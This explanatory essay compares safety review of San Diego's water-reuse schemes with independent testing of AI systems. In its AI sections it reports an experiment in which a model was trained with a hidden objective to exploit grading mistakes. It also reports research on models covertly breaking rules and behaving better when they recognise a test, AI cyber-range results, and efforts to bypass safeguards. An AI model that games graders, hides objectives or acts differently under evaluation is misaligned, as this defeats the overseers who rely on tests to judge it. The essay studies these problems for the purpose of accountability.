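Even honest and capable panels can mislead the public if somebody else chooses which verdict people hear. Take the strict panel from the earlier example, which wrongly passes 10% of unsafe plants. The owner of an unsafe plant hires five such panels, which work separately, and plans to publish one favourable report. The chance that all five catch the problem is 0.9⁵, or 59%. So the chance that at least one of them passes the plant is

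1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41%.

| Panels hired | Chance that at least one passes an unsafe plant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

A resident who was 50% confident that a plant was safe could become about 90% confident after one strict panel passed it. If the resident knew that the owner had hired five such panels and would publish any pass, a published pass would justify only about 71% confidence. This is because almost every safe plant would get at least one pass from five panels, but so would 41% of the unsafe ones.

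Opponents can do the same thing in reverse. A strict panel fails 5% of safe plants, so opponents who hire five such panels to examine a safe plant have a 23% chance of getting at least one bad report.

A utility can guard against this suspicion by naming its panel before the work starts and promising to publish whatever the panel concludes. It could also hire five panels and publish all five reports. Five passes would be extremely strong evidence that the plant is safe, because only one unsafe plant in 100,000 would get them. These figures hold only if the panels make their mistakes independently.

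### San Diego's two panels

Two panels reviewed San Diego's water reuse plan in 1998, and they disagreed. According to Markus and Torres, a panel of national experts assembled by NWRI recommended going ahead, but a panel of local scientists assembled by the county's Board of Supervisors did not. Shipps's student thesis quotes the national panel's unanimous conclusion that the plan would provide "a safe and appropriate supplemental drinking water supply".

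Shipps writes that the regional water authority arranged the national panel. This fits Markus and Torres's account if the authority asked for the review and NWRI organised it. In that case, one of the project's sponsors had commissioned the favourable review. The county supervisors had no such role, but they were elected politicians in a year when candidates were attacking the project.

The substance of the panels' disagreement is harder to establish. Markus and Torres do not give the local scientists' reasons. Shipps says the opposing panel was the National Research Council's, probably by mistake, since the council's "last resort" report was about potable reuse in general. The best guide to the scientific objections is what other critics argued at the time. Rick Gersberg, a professor of public health at San Diego State University, told Balint that he was a "skeptical proponent" in the 1990s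 and worried about endocrine disrupters, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Balint does not say whether Gersberg sat on the panel.

Daniel Okun, the retired engineering professor, opposed the plan for two main reasons. One was that water may contain any of nearly 100,000 contaminants, many of which laboratories cannot detect and nobody has studied. This is true, but it also applies to San Diego's existing supply, because the Colorado River carries treated sewage from more than 200 communities, including Las Vegas.

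Okun also objected to the risk of accidents and human error. Harold Bailey, who chaired the research committee of an industry foundation, replied that each treatment would catch whatever the previous one missed. That is a good answer to the failure of a single machine, but it is less convincing about human error because the same staff run all the machines.

The national panel and Okun could both have been right. Okun accepted that the technology worked, and whether to take any additional risk depended partly on how much the city needed the water.

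Suppose a resident was 50% confident that the plan was safe, then learned that one panel had approved it and the local panel had rejected it. If both panels were as strict as the one in the example, the resident's confidence should drop to about 35%, because strict panels rarely reject a safe plan and so the no outweighs the yes. If the local panel was instead so cautious that it rejected half of all safe plans, along with 95% of unsafe ones, its no would be much weaker evidence, and the two verdicts together should raise confidence to about 83%. The resident could not work out which case was closer to the truth by counting votes, but might have been able to by reading the local panel's reasons.

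State health officials had also endorsed the process after the pilot tests. Residents therefore had good reason to believe the plant would make clean water when it was working properly, but less reason to believe it would always work properly. Because other water was available, they could reasonably support a delay until the local scientists' objections had been answered, but not conclude that the water was dangerous.

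Expert opinion later moved closer to the national panel's view. The Los Angeles Times' *Report backs greater use of recycled wastewater* (2012) describes how the National Research Council backed away from the "last resort" advice in a new report. Jörg Drewes, a member of the committee that wrote the report, said reused water could be as safe as existing supplies. The committee could draw on more years of operating experience than anyone had in 1998.

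### When the organisation fails

Years of good operation reveal little about a failure that happens once in several decades. Binz and colleagues argue that water regulators are good at managing frequent problems with small consequences, such as low levels of a known chemical, but pay too little attention to rare disasters. They are especially worried about disasters caused by people. For example, an inattentive employee could let pathogens bypass purification even if every machine worked as designed.

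Binz and colleagues' example from the water industry is Milwaukee, where an outbreak of *Cryptosporidium* made more than 400,000 people ill in 1993. Milwaukee's system was not a reuse scheme. They write that hundreds of residents had telephoned the utility about discoloured, smelly water, and that operators did not monitor the water properly or respond to the complaints. The utility was following conventional regulatory standards at the time.

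In 1998, Mike Espiritu, a former water quality superintendent in San Diego, responded to comparisons with Milwaukee by calling the outbreak there "an aberration" and saying San Diego's safeguards would prevent such an accident. Yelles quotes him as explaining, "Every one of their multiple barrier systems broke down." That breakdown is a reason to worry about relying on multiple barriers. If three barriers each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together on one day in a million, but they may fail together far more often if the same overstretched team maintains them all.

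California's four-log margin has a similar weakness. It depends on the control system detecting the loss of the ultraviolet lamps and dealing with it within 15 minutes. If staff had switched off a troublesome alarm, and the automatic shutoff with it, the lamps could be out all day. The plant would then remove 14 logs of viruses instead of the required 16, leaving 100 times the permitted number in the water.

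Testing water in a laboratory can't reveal whether a plant's staff ignore alarms. Binz and colleagues want utilities to develop a safety culture, meaning shared attitudes and habits that put safety first in everyday work. Staff would report near misses without fear of punishment, and utilities would share the reports so others could learn from them. The researchers also want an independent organisation to audit how the plants are managed.

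They take their models from industries that acted only after disasters. After a 1995 airliner crash in Colombia, American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed a team to study accidents and recommend changes. The team estimates that its work cut the death rate in commercial aviation by 83% in ten years, although others calculate a smaller drop. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant for five or six weeks every two years.

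The water industry does not seem to have published a direct rebuttal. A Californian water association even republished a summary of the argument by Kiparsky and Binz, in *Before DPR Begins, Legal Experts Call for Stronger Safety Culture, Independent Oversight*. The industry generally holds, as Binz and colleagues also describe, that backup equipment, constant monitoring and certified operators will prevent such failures. California's final rule goes somewhat further, requiring a utility to show that it has the managerial and financial capacity to run the plant. After the first year, the utility must also report any process failures and what it did about them. The rule also provides for an independent advisory panel. A nationwide auditor would be harder to arrange, and the researchers concede there may be too few direct reuse plants to support one.

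The nuclear institute does badly on the four questions about independence. Industry executives sit on its board, many of its inspectors work for other nuclear plants, and its president presents the inspection results privately to the companies' chief executives. Yet its inspectors found serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the government regulator then shut down. The companies had a strong reason to want faults found, because the accident at Three Mile Island had stalled the American nuclear industry for decades. Water utilities have a similar reason, since an outbreak at one reuse plant could turn people against all reuse plants. But an industry that fears for its reputation also has a reason to keep the faults it finds secret, and residents who never see the inspectors' reports cannot tell whether it has fixed those faults.

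## Independent testing of AI systems

A resident who doubts a utility's results can send a bottle of tap water to another laboratory. A researcher who doubts an AI developer's results can likewise test the released product. But the tests that reveal the most about what a model could do are those run before its release or with its safeguards switched off, and they require the developer's help. Evaluators who get this help could lose it if they annoy the developer.

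### The evaluators

The British government runs and funds the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI chooses its own tests and publishes results under its own name, so it is more independent of the developers than most expert panels are of the utility they review. It still relies on developers to provide unreleased models. British ministers also want AI companies to invest in the country, and they signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI in July 2025.

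The American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues credit it and AISI with finding, before release, safety problems that the developers then fixed. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its independence is now in doubt. An Associated Press story of November 2026 reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026), and that its officials had been reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

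Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The quality of CAISSI's tests may not have suffered, but the White House has its own reasons to want a particular model released or held back, and outsiders cannot check the centre's work if it doesn't publish any.

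METR, an American non-profit, is funded by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR saw more confidential information than usual, and a condition of access was that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this and said that it had not agreed to the same condition for its other reports. A reader can therefore trust that the findings are METR's own, but a harsher report might not have been published.

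Commercial evaluators may depend on developers for income as well as access. One of them, Irregular, tests models' hacking abilities and has published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Another, Scale AI, worked with CAISSI on a test of the risks models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as an aid for government agencies. Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Meta's competitors might reasonably ask who else had seen the test questions, though the purchase is no reason to think the test is bad.

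### Frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside checks to go much deeper. Their frontier AI audit combines verification and evaluation. In verification, the auditor checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power the company used to train a model. In evaluation, the auditor measures how the company and its systems perform against a standard. Both are necessary because a company that promises very little could keep every promise and still fall short of the standard.

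The auditors would read company records, interview staff, and examine the model's inner workings and training process. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues expect today's reliance on public information to become a bigger handicap, because companies may use their most dangerous systems only internally or withhold details that would help criminals. Models may also start doing badly on tests on purpose.

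An experiment at Anthropic suggests that testers' access to a model can affect what they find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit known mistakes in the programs that grade models' answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know this, to investigate the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure the size of the advantage, but assessments that use only public products may miss similar problems.

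Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier developers meet at least the first of their four levels, which matches the best current practice, and that the leading companies reach the second soon. An auditor at the second level examines the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make safety decisions. An evaluator who tests only a released model could miss a more powerful model that staff are already using, or a security weakness that would let a thief copy either model. The top two levels are not feasible yet, so even an honest company cannot prove to a determined sceptic that it is not deceiving its auditors.

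Developers change their models and the surrounding software so often that an accurate audit could become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions change. Auditors would supplement occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring, and would reassess the system after a new release or a serious incident.

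The proposal also addresses the weaknesses in independence that affected the water panels. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and choose their own measures of success. They would have to wait before joining a company they had audited, and company staff would have to wait before becoming auditors. Standard terms of engagement would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues are less sure how auditors should be paid, and they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

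The public would often get only a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator read the full version. Withholding material that could help an attacker is reasonable, but ordinary readers would have to trust that the summary was fair. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. Nobody has yet set up such a body for AI or agreed on the safety standards it would need to hold companies to.

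### Inside Zero Energy

AISI's test of two OpenAI models shows what an outside evaluator can establish with a developer's cooperation. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing confidential research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

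AISI staff had planted a weakness in each of their earlier ranges for the models to find. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of them, a small and poorly defended company network. Zero Energy had much stronger defences and no planted weakness.

AISI measured whether a model working alone could take administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI gave it the objective and no further help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs:

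| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

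The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹²), so the true rate under these conditions is probably above 78%. GPT-6 Astra's record excludes any runs that did not finish, and would be slightly worse if those counted as failures.

The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the models did not refuse. The network had automated protection, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

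The test may also have been harder than a real attack in some ways. The simulated company had no employees for an attacker to trick and no neglected old machines, which many real companies have. AISI thinks the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person to steer them.

AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models therefore skipped a stage that AISI had meant to include, and the result is not evidence of whether they would have got through it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the mistake alone did not make the task easy. The disclosure is also a good sign about AISI, because an evaluator that only wanted a dramatic headline would have had a reason to leave the mistake out.

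This is strong evidence for a claim about danger, because a model that lacked the ability to break into a well-defended network would hardly have done it twelve times in a row. AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's label for a very high level of hacking ability. However, OpenAI had little to lose from this finding, because it had already announced the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and a report that a model is alarmingly capable also helps to advertise it.

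AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are for the public. The test was not designed to find out whether the models are safe to use. It resembles a measurement of raw sewage, which designers can use to work out how much the treatment has to remove but not whether the treatment works.

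The safeguards are the equivalent of water treatment, and the figures on their performance come from the company. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 91.5% refusal rate is little more than 1-log (90%) removal. The comparison is rough, because the requests were chosen to defeat the safeguards and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

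OpenAI also had outsiders try to break the safeguards before it released GPT-6 Astra, and trained the model to resist the methods they found. The outsiders may well have found real weaknesses, but a customer deciding how far to rely on the safeguards would still want an evaluator outside OpenAI to publish a refusal rate, and ideally to be as open about conditions and mistakes as AISI was over Zero Energy.

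AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release, and published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. It expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, nobody can conclude from Zero Energy that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors'.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump between generations on different tests, which involve real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the challenges rated hard, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%. Neither solved any in the highest category, "Elite". The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's result was a quirk of one simulated network. Models can also still improve their scores on Irregular's test, whereas a model that beats Zero Energy every time can only do so faster or more cheaply.

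### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model may similarly detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test without anyone programming it to. Possible cues include an implausibly neat scenario, an obviously invented company name, or a task that resembles a published test from the model's training data.

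Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the people in the study. Newer models are better at most things and are unlikely to have become worse at this.

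A model that recognises a test can undermine it by behaving differently, and researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this sometimes happens. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% after it. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

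This weakens a pass much more than a failure. Suppose there are 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, and a test that works like the strict panel of water experts, passing 95 of the safe models and 10 of the unsafe ones. Now suppose that half of the 90 unsafe models it would have caught recognise the test and behave well:

| | No model recognises the test | Half of those it would catch recognise it |
|---|---|---|
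| Unsafe models that pass | 10 | 55 |
| Chance that a model that passes is safe | 90% | 63% |
| Chance that a model that fails is unsafe | 95% | 90% |

A failed test is usually still convincing evidence that a model is unsafe, because an unsafe model that recognises the test has no reason to fail it. But a model that realises a scenario is fictional may play along and do something it would never do to real people, and evaluators could then mistake the role-play for evidence of real danger.

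High scores on ability tests are more believable than low ones, because a model can pretend to be unable to break into a network but cannot break in without the ability to do so. Evaluation awareness therefore does not undermine the Zero Energy result. It would matter more if a powerful new model scored unexpectedly badly.

Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, base them on records of real use, or read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, which helps only if the model writes down what influences its behaviour. More realistic tests will cost more and still differ from real use in some ways, so someone has to keep monitoring how a model behaves after its release, just as a utility keeps monitoring a membrane that passed its challenge test.

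### What the law requires

Federal testing of AI systems in the United States is formally voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draft a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. The finished framework covers the models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

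Developers may not feel free to refuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

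The public cannot read the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the main documents.

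The government's letter to Protect Democracy lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published on a little-known website and linking to the letter, identifies one of the records as the seven-page AI framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

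Some secrecy makes sense, because if the exact tests were public, developers could train their models to pass them and criminals might learn from them. But Protect Democracy also asked which "trusted partners" take part and what legal authority the government has, and the government could answer those questions without revealing the tests. A customer who doesn't know the standard can learn very little from the fact that a model was reviewed, because the government might have stopped a dangerous model or might have read the results and let every model through.

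State law requires companies to disclose their use of outside testing but does not require them to use it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach and does not require an outside audit either.

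The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which most leading developers have signed. The code commits them to using qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they look for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Because there are so few evaluators, the second exception could apply often. The European Commission can also test models itself or appoint experts to do it, and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

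### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would have overridden some state laws.

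The argument for licensing evaluators is that few people can tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, and a developer that can hire anybody may hire whoever is easiest to satisfy. A regulator could refuse a licence to an incompetent evaluator or revoke the licence of one that hid a bad result. American utilities already have to use certified laboratories when testing whether drinking water meets federal limits.

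Water laboratories are easier to certify than AI evaluators, because an inspector can send them a sample with known contents and check whether they identify those contents. AI regulators could do something similar by giving applicants a model with a planted fault, as Anthropic's researchers did with four teams. This would show whether an evaluator can find that kind of fault, but it would be weaker evidence of whether they can find dangers that nobody knows how to plant.

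Opponents can point out that licences do not remove conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, employed licensed accountants. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. A licensed AI evaluator that the developer chooses and pays would have the same conflict of interest.

Licensing could also make a shortage worse. AI changes so fast that licensing rules might require evaluators to keep running tests that every model now passes, as the Astra models do on Zero Energy. Whoever grants the licences can also punish evaluators for unwelcome findings. This is a serious concern in the United States, where the government's testing centre has moved closer to the White House and no longer publishes its research. Outsiders with no hope of official approval may also be the people most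 likely to find a fault.

Much of this objection disappears if a licence is required only for reports that satisfy a legal duty. Everyone else could still test released models and publish what they found. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who do this in good faith, along with tiered accreditation for auditors. A licence this limited would be worth having, but it would matter less than taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A regulator could assign evaluators from a list and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. A developer with a dangerous model could then no longer look for the one evaluator in ten that would pass it.

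## Demonstration plants and supervised trials

A utility often builds a small purification plant before a full-size one. Engineers use the small plant to collect evidence for regulators, and residents can visit to see the treatment. A plant can serve one of these purposes well and the other badly, because regulators need months of measurements, while visitors see only what is on show that day.

San Diego's plant served as both a demonstration and a supervised trial. Its supporters give the plant and the publicity around it much of the credit for winning over a city that had rejected potable reuse in the 1990s.

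### San Diego's demonstration plant

In October 2007 San Diego's council told city staff to find out whether purified wastewater could safely go into the San Vicente reservoir. The resulting project included a plant that could purify a million gallons a day, an expert panel, a study of the reservoir, cost and energy estimates, a pipeline route, talks with regulators and a publicity programme. Steirer and Thorsen (2013) describe it in *Potable reuse: developing a new source of water for San Diego*. Steirer directed the project for the city, and Thorsen worked on it for a communications firm, so neither is a neutral judge of its success.

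The plant used the same purification steps as Orange County's. The 12-month formal test began in August 2011. Laboratories ran more than 9,000 tests covering 342 chemicals, microbes and other measures of water quality, and the water met every state and federal drinking water standard. Staff also checked each treatment step continuously or daily.

The city sent the purified water to irrigation and industrial customers, including a golf course and a cemetery, rather than to the reservoir, so a failure at the plant would not have reached anyone's tap. Engineers ran a computer model 18 times to find out how the reservoir would behave. In every situation they expected, the simulated reservoir diluted the purified water at least 200-fold.

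The National Water Research Institute organised the expert panel at the state health department's request. The panel's ten members unanimously endorsed the project. The City of San Diego's *Water Purification Demonstration Project Report* (2013) lists among them Richard Gersberg, the public health professor who had been a "skeptical proponent" in the 1990s. His endorsement is more persuasive than one from somebody who had always been in favour. Another member worked for the Orange County Water District.

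The panel sounded rather like a supporter when it called the project "a landmark development in the acceptance and furtherance of indirect potable reuse". The city's report also lists two institute employees among the project's consultants, though perhaps only because they managed the panel. Both state regulators gave the scheme conceptual approval, and in April 2013 the council unanimously adopted the project's findings.

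### What visitors saw

The City of San Diego's demonstration plant opened in June 2011 and offered weekly tours. Guests heard a talk about the city's water supply, then followed a blue path past the equipment. Stickers along the path showed water full of microbes at the start and clear water at the end. Engineers and plant operators led the tours because a student survey had found that people trusted scientists most for information about water. By the end of 2012, the city had given 243 tours to more than 3,200 people.

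At the end, guests compared bottles of recycled water, tap water and purified water. In Scientific American's *Drinking from the Toilet*, the reporter identified all three by sight. The tap water looked slightly yellow and the purified water sparkled. The reporter wanted to drink the purified water, but Steirer said neither staff nor visitors were allowed to.

Visitors could see that the equipment existed and talk to operators who were willing to answer questions. Someone who knew about membranes could ask how often they leaked. But water can look clear and still contain enough viruses to make people ill, and the stickers would have shown clean water at the end of the path even if the plant had broken down that morning.

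The engineers' claims were sometimes more careful than those in the publicity. Shane Trussell, who led the engineering, told Scientific American, "We can never say that we've removed every pathogen from the water". The City of San Diego's *Pure Water San Diego FAQ*, dated May 2026, states that "all potentially harmful substances are taken out". It cites more than 50,000 tests at the plant, but no number of tests could prove that claim, so residents have more reason to believe Trussell's statement.

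### When opinion changed

Steirer and Thorsen cite polls as evidence that their outreach was valuable. The share of San Diegans who favoured adding purified recycled water to the drinking supply rose from 26% in 2004 to 73% in 2012. LAist's *The Curious Case of SoCalians Who Are Okay With Drinking Poo Water*, which repeats figures from the New York Times, reports that opposition fell from 63% in 2004 to 25% in 2011.

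Nearly all of this happened before the plant opened. Pollsters carried out the 2011 survey in late March and early April, according to the San Diego County Water Authority's *2011 Public Opinion Poll Report* (2011), and the first visitors arrived in June. A majority across the county was already in favour two years earlier, according to the Authority's *2009 Public Opinion Poll Report* (2009).

| Poll | Area | Favour | Oppose | Unsure |
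|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | City | 26% | 64% | 10% |
| 2005 | County | 28% | 63% | 10% |
| March 2009 | County | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| March–April 2011 | City | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| *June 2011: plant opens* | | | | |
| July 2012 | City | 73% | 23% | 4% |

(The figures are rounded, and differ by a point or two from those in the press.)

Support in the city rose 47 points between 2004 and 2012, and 42 of those points came before anyone could take a tour. The other five may be sampling error, because each city poll questioned about 400 people, and two polls of that size can easily differ by six points when nobody has changed their mind. Opposition was 23% both before and after tours began, so if anyone did change their mind, it was mostly people who had been unsure.

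Slides that city staff showed councillors in September 2011 wrongly date the 2011 poll to August, when the plant had been open for two months (City of San Diego, 2011). The mistake may have been innocent, but anyone who relied on the slides could have concluded that the tours came before the change of opinion.

Slides by the City of San Diego (2013) show that 80% of residents polled in 2011 had not heard of the demonstration project, and that the figure was still 80% after a year of tours, leaflets and inserts in water bills. The share who had heard of the project and knew that it was about drinking water fell from 11% to 6%. When the pollsters described the project, 77% of people supported it in 2011 and 78% in 2012.

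The visitors were also too few to move a poll by themselves. San Diego supplied water to 1.3 million people, so even if all 3,200 guests had been residents who switched from opposing potable reuse to supporting it, support would have risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. Some guests were not residents and came from as far away as Tajikistan.

The latest figure, 76% support in 2024, comes from Doug Campbell, a city official, in a video series by waterloop, a non-profit news outlet. Waterloop made the series with an association that promotes water reuse, and one of the series' sponsors, the engineering company CDM Smith, had staff on the demonstration project. The outlet does not report the survey question, sample or polling method. If the figure is comparable with the earlier ones, support rose by only three percentage points in 12 years of tours.

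Waterloop describes the 76% as "more than acceptance", but acceptance is all that such a poll measures.

### Poll wording

The pollsters asked about "advanced treated recycled water" and named the treatments it would receive. The phrase is accurate but more appealing than "purified sewage", and it probably produced more support. But the wording does not explain the change, because the pollsters had asked the same or nearly the same question in 2004.

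Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers to later ones. In 2009 the pollsters asked near the start what San Diego most needed to do to secure its water, then asked again at the end. The share answering "desalination" rose from 15% to 22%, and "recycled water" rose from 3% to 6%. The pollsters thought their questions had probably influenced people. By the time respondents reached the question about drinking recycled water, they had spent several minutes thinking about shortages.

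The way the city recruited respondents made a much bigger difference. Besides running random telephone polls, the city put an informal survey on its water reuse website in August 2004 and handed out copies at talks. The city's *Water Reuse Study* reports that 61% of the San Diegans who replied by March 2006 were in favour, more than twice the share in the telephone polls of 2004 and 2005. People who look up a water reuse website or attend a talk about it are not typical residents, and neither are people who book a tour.

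### Why opinion changed

Drought is the obvious explanation. In 2009 county residents ranked water availability as their second most important issue, after the economy. The share who remembered hearing appeals to save water had risen from 59% to 82% in a year, and most were ready to accept compulsory cuts. According to LAist, some biotechnology companies talked of leaving San Diego over the shortage. Steirer and Thorsen concede that opinions can shift, "often depending on whether it rains or not".

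But support did not fall when the rain returned. The city's 2011 poll followed a cool, wet year, and 78% of residents considered their water supply reliable, up from 66% in 2004. Yet 68% still supported reuse. The drought may have made people consider an idea that they then got used to. By 2011 over half of residents also thought water was too expensive, and some may have worried more about the rising price of imported water than about running out.

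Orange County's success probably did more to persuade officials than residents. Steirer said that without it, San Diego would not have been discussing direct reuse. But in 2012 only 16% of San Diegans knew that Orange County used the same process.

The city's earlier publicity might have helped. In 2005 the city brought together 59 residents to discuss ways of reusing water, and they favoured the reservoir scheme. However, in September 2007 the mayor, Jerry Sanders, promised to oppose any "toilet-to-tap" plan, and a year later the San Diego Union-Tribune called the project "a colossal waste of ratepayer dollars". Six months after that editorial, 63% of county residents were in favour. The public seems to have come to support reuse while some of its leaders still opposed it. There are no comparable figures between 2005 and 2009, so it is impossible to tell whether opinion changed suddenly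 or gradually.

The plant most plausibly changed minds among politicians. Sanders and his staff toured it, as did members of the city council, which had cancelled the 1990s scheme. A councillor who has seen the equipment and read the panel's report may find it easier to vote yes and to defend that vote in an election, but the polls cannot test this.

Some old divisions also remained. In the 2011 poll, white, Latino and Asian residents all averaged just under 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly in favour) to 4 (strongly opposed), while African American residents averaged 2.63. Only about 30 African American residents took part, so their average is imprecise, but it is consistent with the fears people had expressed in the 1990s about where the water would go. The city hired four multicultural consultants for the demonstration project, but the sample was too small to show whether they made a difference.

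### Do tours work?

People generally expect a demonstration to reassure them. In a 2016 survey of Californian voters for Xylem, a company that sells water treatment equipment, 88% said that seeing one would make them more comfortable with recycled water. Xylem has a commercial interest in the result, and respondents were predicting their reactions rather than reporting them after a visit.

More than 98% of visitors surveyed at the end of San Diego's tour rated it excellent or good, and nearly all found it informative. But visitors who enjoyed the tour may have supported reuse before they came. In response to complaints, the city bought a better sound system and made a video for people who could not manage the walk.

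Students at San Diego State University came closer to measuring a change in November 2010, when they telephoned 626 residents and read them a description of the project. Support was 63%, and it rose to 78% after the same people were told more about the treatment. (Steirer and Thorsen date this study to 2012 and give the 78% as the response to the first description.) Some people may have changed their answer because the caller plainly expected the information to matter, and nobody called back a month later to check whether the effect lasted.

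The county's 2009 poll tried something similar with people who did not already strongly favour drinking recycled water. After being told that California's standards were very strict and that the water would exceed them, 44% said they would accept it. That included 67% of those already somewhat in favour but only 15% of those strongly opposed. If tours work the same way, they will mostly strengthen support among people who are already mildly in favour.

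A caller could have read out that statement about any proposed plant, including a badly designed one, and so could a tour guide.

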